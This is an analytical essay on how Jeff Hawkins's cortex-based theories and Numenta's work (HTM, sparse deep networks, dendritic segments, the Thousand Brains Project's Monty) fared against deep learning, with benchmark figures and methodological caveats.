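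Hawkins objected that the artificial neurons in one of Hinton's best-known designs were "not even close" to real ones. He said he was surprised by how few people thought they needed to understand the brain. Hinton had given his reason in a talk the year before: "There's not much point in making things work worse." Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer, took a similar view. His team included neuroscientists and drew on biology, but was "not slavish to it". Hinton called Hawkins's algorithms "disappointing" because of their results, and Hawkins had few results to offer in reply.

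Peter Norvig and Andrew Ng had been kinder to Hawkins, because he had correctly identified that deep learning was still weak on sequences. Norvig expected researchers to pay more attention to change over time as they moved from still images to video and from phrases to whole sentences. Within months, in September 2014, three Google researchers, including Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever, translated whole sentences with LSTM networks. In 2017 another Google team introduced the transformer, a network that weighs the relevance of each word in a passage to the others. Both systems learned by backpropagation, the kind of method Hawkins had rejected.

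The same thing happened with the applications that he discussed in *On Intelligence*:

| Application | Method that delivered it |
|---|---|
| Speech | Deep networks trained on recordings and transcripts. OpenAI's Whisper (2022), a transformer, learned from 680,000 hours of audio. |
| Vision | Convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns across a whole image, and later transformers. |
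| Self-driving cars | Deep networks that interpret cameras and other sensors, combined with maps and planning software. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. |
| Weather | Neural networks trained on decades of past weather. The European forecasting centre put one into regular service in February 2025, alongside its physics simulation. |
| Protein structure | DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 (2020), a deep network trained on known structures. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. |

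Brain research has its best claim to some credit in computer vision. Convolutional networks go back to a design that Kunihiko Fukushima published in 1980 and based on experiments on the visual cortex of cats. But those experiments dated from around 1960, and Fukushima borrowed one useful finding from them without waiting for a theory of the whole cortex. His approach was close to what Hinton recommended.

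Hawkins's forecast that the "Intels and Microsofts" of hierarchical memory would start by 2014 failed, because no such industry exists. DeepMind, founded in 2010, comes closest to the company he had in mind. That year its co-founder Demis Hassabis reportedly mentioned both HTM and Hinton's networks in a talk on viable approaches to general AI, but DeepMind then became known for its work with deep networks.

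### Does next-word prediction vindicate him?

Large language models provide a better defence of Hawkins. They get most of their knowledge from being trained to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a huge body of text. To do this well, a model has to learn grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. Hawkins deserves credit for putting prediction at the centre of intelligence in 2004, when many AI researchers were more concerned with sorting inputs into categories.

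Language models did not get their training method, predicting the next word, from Hawkins or from any theory of the cortex. In 1913 the mathematician Andrey Markov studied how each letter in a Russian poem depended on the ones before it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of English texts around 1950, and IBM's speech researchers built programs to predict words in the 1970s. The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a recurrent network to predict the next word of simple sentences in 1990. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published a larger neural network for the same task in 2003, a year before *On Intelligence*. Neuroscience did influence language models in an older and more general way, because neural networks descend from simplified models of nerve cells from the 1940s.

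Numenta tried next-word prediction too. Hawkins's slides show a demonstration in which CEPT Systems, later renamed Cortical.io, turned each word into a sparse pattern on a grid of 128 by 128 bits. Words with related meanings shared bits. The cortical learning algorithm was then trained on three-word sentences such as "wolf eats mice" and "coyote eats rodent". When it received "fox eats", it predicted "rodent", although the sentences on the slide never mention a fox, because the pattern for "fox" overlaps with those for similar animals. The example illustrates fairly well how sparse patterns let a program generalise, but it is closer in scale to Elman's experiment than to a modern language model.

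Hawkins thought intelligence required more than prediction. In the same slides he listed six principles that he called "necessary and sufficient for biological and machine intelligence": learning continuously from a stream, a hierarchy of regions, memory for sequences, sparse distributed representations, combining sensing with movement, and attention. Language models handle sequences, have many layers and use a mechanism called attention, although it is not a model of attention in the brain. But their weights generally stop changing once training ends, most of their internal activity is not sparse in Hawkins's sense, and they can learn from text alone, without movement. Their success is evidence that at least some of the six principles are not necessary.

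In September 2014, Hawkins told Gigaom that AI would settle on a dominant approach by the end of the 2020s (Harris, 2014, *In Search of the Universal Algorithm*). He said it would use universal algorithms that work on many problems, learn mainly from patterns in time, keep learning as new data arrives, and be "memory-based, not mathematically based". With three years left, he looks right about the universal algorithms and half right about time, since transformers process sequences but also do well on still images. The last two predictions look wrong so far, because the dominant approach learns by calculating errors and adjusting weights, mostly before the model is used.

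### Was the trial too small?

A defender can also argue that nobody gave Hawkins's ideas a proper trial. In 2018 he worked with five other neuroscientists, most of them self-taught, while DeepMind employed hundreds of AI researchers. Numenta listed 20 employees in November 2024. Nobody outside Numenta can compare the two companies' budgets exactly, but Google reportedly paid several hundred million dollars for DeepMind in 2014. Hawkins planned to visit DeepMind in April 2018, but the meeting never took place. According to The New York Times, he and Hassabis had agreed that almost nobody there would understand his work.

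Numenta stayed small partly by choice. In the Gigaom interview, quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI, Yai AI* (2014), Hawkins said, "Our approach is to stay small as long as possible," because a large company commits itself to one path and becomes obsolete. Choice may not have been the only reason, since VentureBeat had described Numenta in late 2012 as looking for outside capital and strategic partners.

Deep learning's breakthrough also came from a small team. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Sutskever, entered a contest to recognise objects in photographs. They trained their network for about a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Its error rate was about 15 per cent, against 26 per cent for the next best entry. Most of the money came after this result, including Google's purchase of their three-person company the following year.

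The comparison is somewhat unfair to Numenta. Hinton's team could draw on decades of published work on neural networks and on more than a million photographs that other people had labelled. Numenta had to invent most of its methods, and it was also trying to explain biology. Having too few people could well explain why it didn't build the general vision system that Hawkins said in 2014 it was working on.

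A lack of money is a much weaker explanation for the results on small problems. HTM took less than five minutes to run on the New York taxi data, and it still lost to an LSTM that two university researchers had tuned. Vicarious is further evidence that funding was not the only obstacle, since $250 million did not produce a general brain-based AI there. It is an imperfect test of Hawkins's theory, because George had moved on to different algorithms and the company worked partly on robots.

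## From HTM to sparse deep networks and the Thousand Brains Project

In 2019 Numenta began building parts of its theory of the neocortex into the deep networks Hawkins had dismissed. Its researchers said they did this because small disturbances in the input could badly disrupt such networks. They thought the brain avoided this problem because "biological networks rely on sparse representations". In Numenta's January 2025 announcement, Hawkins described the work as half of a "dual mission" to reverse-engineer the neocortex and use its principles to advance AI.

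A network has weight sparsity if most of its connection weights are zero, and activation sparsity if most of its units output zero for any given input. HTM had used both since the start of its second generation.

### A sparse layer for ordinary networks

Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019), in *How Can We Be So Dense?*, turned HTM's spatial pooler into a layer that fits into a standard deep network. Each unit connects to a random subset of the units below it, and this subset stays fixed during training. For each input, only the k most active units in a layer keep their outputs, and the rest output zero. A "boosting" rule favours units that have rarely been in the top k, so that the same few units are not always selected. Backpropagation trains the weights as usual.

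The argument for robustness is a matter of counting. Suppose a unit stores a pattern of 24 active inputs and responds if at least 12 of them are on. Noise can then wipe out half the pattern without stopping the response, but unrelated patterns might also trigger it. If there are n inputs and a random pattern also has 24 active, the chance of a false match is

P = Σ C(24, b) × C(n − 24, 24 − b) / C(n, 24), summed over b from 12 to 24,

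where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 100 inputs, about one random pattern in 800 matches by mistake. With 1,000 inputs, the chance falls to about 3 in 10^15. Real patterns are not spread so evenly, which makes false matches more common than this.

Ahmad and Scheinkman tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by turning up to half of each test image's pixels nearly white. On clean images, their best sparse network scored 99.1 per cent and a similar dense one 99.3 per cent. Across eleven noise levels, from none to half the pixels, the sparse network averaged 94.3 per cent and the dense one 88.2 per cent. On noisy recordings of single spoken words, the sparse network gave 29 per cent more correct answers than the dense one.

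Sparse weights helped only when combined with sparse activity. When the last hidden layer had sparse weights but all its units could stay active, accuracy across the noise levels fell to 64.2 per cent. The comparison did not include a dense network trained on noisy examples, a common remedy for sensitivity to noise, so it is unclear whether sparsity works better.

### Less arithmetic, but not much more speed

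Sparsity should also reduce the computation a network needs. A multiplication in a layer affects the output only if both the weight and the incoming activity are non-zero. If 5 per cent of the weights and 10 per cent of the activities are non-zero, and the zeros fall independently, only 0.5 per cent of the multiplications remain (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005), a 200-fold reduction.

Ordinary chips gain little speed from sparsity. They are fast because they fetch long runs of neighbouring numbers and multiply them together. In a sparse network the nonzero numbers are scattered, so the program has to keep an index of their positions and look up each pair. Those lookups can take longer than the multiplications they avoid. Sparse activity adds more work, because the set of active units changes with every input and the program has to find them again each time. Ahmad and Scheinkman's sparse networks ran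 no faster than their dense ones.

Hunter, Spracklen and Ahmad (2021), in *Two Sparsities Are Better Than One*, measured how much of the theoretical saving was lost on an Intel processor. When 96 per cent of both the weights and the activations were zero, the theoretical saving was 625-fold. Intel's mathematics library ran no faster if the non-zero numbers were scattered, and almost six times as fast if they came in blocks.

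Hunter and colleagues arranged the zeros to suit the chip. If five filters are each 80 per cent zero, a designer can place their non-zero weights so that no two overlap, and combine the five into one full filter. The chip multiplies the active inputs by this filter, then uses a label on each weight to add the product to the sum for the original filter. They built this on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. Their network for recognising spoken words was about as accurate as the dense version, with about 5 per cent of its weights and 10 to 12 per cent of its activities non-zero.

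| Version | Copies that fit on the chip | Words per second | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 4 | 12,195 | 1 |
| Sparse weights | 24 | 689,655 | 56.5 |
| Sparse weights and activity | 20 | 1,369,863 | 112.3 |

A single copy of the fully sparse network was 33.6 times as fast as a single dense one. Skipping multiplications explains only part of the gain. Keeping 5 per cent of the weights can reduce the number of multiplications by at most a factor of 20, yet sparse weights alone gave a speed-up of 56.5. The sparse networks also ran on custom circuits and needed less memory, while the dense one ran on the chip maker's general-purpose software. On a conventional 24-core Intel processor, the best available software ran the weight-sparse network only 3 times as fast as the dense one.

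Numenta nevertheless aimed its business at conventional processors, in partnership with Intel. In January 2023 it announced that its version of the language model BERT ran 123 times as fast on a new Intel processor as the standard version did on an AMD processor. The figure is the company's own and reflects differences in both the model and the chip. Intel promotes Numenta's platform to its customers for "performance improvements in deep learning inference" (running trained networks).

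In August 2023, Numenta launched a product that reused the name NuPIC but had little in common with the HTM software. The new product let companies run large language models on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips. Numenta promised "disruptive performance" and had released a second version by late 2024.

### Dendrites that select a task

Numenta's most distinctive contribution to deep learning came from the segments of HTM's cells, which stand for the branches, or dendrites, of real neurons. Iyer, Grewal and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding Catastrophe*, gave the units of a deep network similar segments to reduce catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task overwrites an old one. Each unit's output is

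y = (w·x + b) × σ(max_j u_j·c)

The first bracket is the usual weighted sum of the inputs x. The vector c describes the context, u_j holds the weights of segment j, and σ maps the strongest segment's response to a number between 0 and 1. The signal passes through when a segment matches the context and is suppressed when the match is poor. Only the most active units in the layer then keep their outputs. Different tasks therefore use partly overlapping groups of units, and learning mainly changes the group in use.

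A simulated robot arm learned ten tasks at once, such as opening a drawer and pushing an object. The network with dendrites succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time, compared with 76.6 per cent for a standard network. On the hardest task, picking up an object and placing it, the rates were 47.7 and 17.3 per cent. Both networks received the number of the current task, and a larger standard network did no better. The way the dendrites used this information therefore probably helped.

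The second test used handwritten digits with their pixels rearranged. Each of 100 tasks had its own fixed rearrangement, and the network learned the tasks one after another without returning to earlier ones. It finished with 81.4 per cent accuracy over all 100 tasks. Accuracy reached 91.6 per cent when Iyer and colleagues added Synaptic Intelligence, another group's method that protects weights important to earlier tasks. Their claim of more than 90 per cent relies on this combination.

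These tests made the context unusually easy to identify. The program gave the robot the identity of each task. For the digits, the program averaged each task's training images and matched each test image to the nearest average. This works well because every rearrangement puts the bright pixels in different places. A machine in the real world would first have to detect that its task had changed.

### How much of this needed the cortex?

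Neural network researchers had been using sparsity for decades. In 1989 Yann LeCun and two colleagues devised "optimal brain damage", which removes the weights a network needs least. That same year, other researchers analysed networks in which only the k most active units stay active. In 2015 Song Han and colleagues removed almost 90 per cent of the weights from a leading image network without losing accuracy. Three months before Numenta's first sparse network paper, *Pre-Defined Sparse Neural Networks with Hardware Acceleration* (2018) reported that large, sparse networks generally did better than small, dense ones with the same number of weights, unless they became too sparse.

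The most successful sparse design today is the mixture of experts, which many large language models use. A small "router" sends each fragment of text to only a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights at a time, or 5.5 per cent. The design suits ordinary chips because each expert is a dense block. It dates from a 1991 paper by Robert Jacobs, Hinton and others, and Google researchers adapted it for large language networks in 2017. Numenta's work on deep learning began later, so neither pruning nor the mixture of experts can have come from it.

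Neuroscience deserves some credit for sparsity. Ahmad and Scheinkman point out that it was a main motive for the older research on sparse representations, including Pentti Kanerva's 1988 model of memory. Numenta also combined sparse weights with sparse activity when few others did, and its simulated dendrites were a useful way to separate tasks.

This supports the weak claim that ideas from the cortex can improve neural networks. It gives little support to the necessity claim, because all of these networks learned by backpropagation and engineers found similar improvements without a theory of the cortex. Numenta had in effect adopted Hinton's approach to borrowing from the brain. In *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (October 2026), Sussillo was still looking for places where neuroscience and AI might meet after growing apart.

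### The theory when the five years ran out

Hawkins had meanwhile moved away from the strict hierarchy of his 2004 account. In the Thousand Brains Theory, which he and his colleagues developed in papers from 2017 to 2019, every cortical column learns complete models of objects. A column is a patch of cortex about half a millimetre wide whose cells respond to the same small area of a sense organ.

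According to the theory, a column can do this because its sensor moves. A fingertip touches only one spot on a cup at a time, but the column also receives information about the finger's movement. It uses this to track the finger's position in a reference frame, a set of coordinates fixed to the cup, and stores each feature with its location. Hawkins proposed that the column tracks this position with cells like grid cells, which neuroscientists first found in an older part of the brain and which represent an animal's position in its surroundings. Many columns hold models of the same cup, and when several sense it at once, they "vote" by exchanging guesses until they agree.

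That was roughly where the theory stood in December 2019, when Hawkins's "less than five years" forecast fell due. Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025) later wrote in *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* that the theory had not explained the connections that carry signals up and down between regions, how the cortex represents objects made of other objects, or what the thalamus does, although sensory input from outside the cortex passes through it. If the forecast was about decoding the cortex, it failed, because these parts were still unexplained.

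In answer, the new version proposes that the thalamus rotates incoming signals to line up with the cortex's models, and that the connections between regions link an object to its parts, such as a cup to the logo printed on it. The paper, which Hawkins and colleagues revised in August 2026, includes predictions for other neuroscientists to test.

### How Monty learns an object

Numenta launched the Thousand Brains Project in 2024 to build AI on this theory. It released the code that November under a licence permitting commercial use, and in January 2025 made the project an independent non-profit. The project's executive director, Viviane Clay, had a team of seven full-time employees. Hawkins became its research adviser and a board member, and Numenta promised not to enforce its related patents.

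The project's software is Monty, named after Vernon Mountcastle. Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, tested it on 77 household objects in a simulator. Monty's camera sees a small patch of an object's surface, 64 by 64 pixels, and measures its distance. From the centre of the patch, the software calculates the surface's location, the direction it faces, its curvature and its colour. A "learning module", the counterpart of a cortical column, stores these as a point in a three-dimensional model. The camera then moves to another spot, and the module updates its position in the model:

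x(t) = x(t−1) + R⁻¹ (y(t) − y(t−1))

Here y is the sensed location in the simulated room, x is the matching location in the object's own coordinates, and R is the object's rotation. During training the program supplies the object's name and rotation and shows the object from up to 14 angles. Monty stores each point after a single look.

To recognise an object, Monty starts with many hypotheses, each combining an object, a rotation and a location on it. After each movement, it compares what the camera sees with the stored points near each hypothesised location. A good match adds evidence for a hypothesis. A surface facing the wrong way reduces the evidence, but a wrong colour never does, so shape matters most. Monty stops when one hypothesis leads by a set margin, or after 500 steps. It can also pick the most informative place to look. If the two leading candidates are a mug and a soup can,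 it moves the camera to where the mug's handle should be. Extra learning modules with their own patches can vote, which reduces the number of steps.

Monty identified 98.6 per cent of the objects in familiar rotations and 93.0 per cent in new ones. It identified 73.1 per cent when the researchers added noise to the new rotations and made every object the same blue.

### Monty against a vision transformer

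Leadholm and colleagues then compared Monty with vision transformers, deep networks that process a whole image at once. They kept Monty's camera in one place so it could not look behind the objects. After one view of each object, Monty recognised about 50 per cent of them in new rotations, while a transformer trained from scratch recognised about 30 per cent. After eight views, Monty reached 88 per cent. A transformer pretrained on 14 million photographs matched Monty at naming objects but was much worse at judging their rotation.

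Monty outperformed the pre-trained transformer most clearly when both systems learned the objects one at a time. Monty's accuracy fell only slightly over the 77 objects, while the transformer forgot earlier objects as it learned new ones.

This is good evidence that Monty learns the shapes of objects from very few examples, but the test conditions favoured it. The objects were still and shown alone, and Monty received exact positions and ready-made measurements of the surface. The transformer trained without artificially varied copies of its images and without replay of earlier objects, which is a common way to reduce forgetting. A program designed to match three-dimensional shapes would have been a harder comparison. Leadholm and colleagues said that their main aim was not to prove Monty superior to all other systems.

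Monty forgets little mainly because it stores each object in a separate model. Together these models contain about 4 million numbers, compared with the transformer's 86 million weights. But the computation needed to recognise an object grows in proportion to the number of objects Monty knows. The researchers estimate that training Monty took 528 million times fewer calculations than training the pre-trained transformer, but nearly all of the transformer's calculations went into learning from photographs of more than 21,000 kinds of thing.

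It is also uncertain how much of Monty's design comes from the cortex. Its columns, reference frames and voting come from the theory, but Monty does not imitate neurons in detail. Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge that its method of weighing hypotheses resembles a particle filter, which robots use to find their position on a map. Monty's success is therefore weak evidence that the brain works the same way.

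### The project and the company in 2026

In September 2025 Monty could not yet handle objects that move or change, or plan actions that alter its surroundings. The Thousand Brains Project's *The Legend of Monty* (2025), a talk Clay gave that December, covered work on object behaviours, action planning, ultrasound and objects made of parts. Language was still a long way off. In the project's question session *Meet Monty 2026* (2025), people asked how soon Monty would learn language and how the approach would extend to abstract thought. The project's *2026 and Beyond* (2025) gives Hawkins's goals for 2026 as expanding the community, building a platform and adding capabilities. Monty has made measurable progress on only one of the problems Hawkins named at Numenta's launch, vision, and only on one part of it.

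Numenta kept the deep learning business. Hawkins had founded the company to replace neural networks, but by then it supplied ways to run them faster. Its chief executive at the time of the split was Subutai Ahmad, who had worked on the HTM tests and all three sparse network papers. Hawkins said the company would use its technology "to advance deep learning based AI", while the non-profit built "an entirely new form of AI". Little public information about Numenta's business has appeared since.
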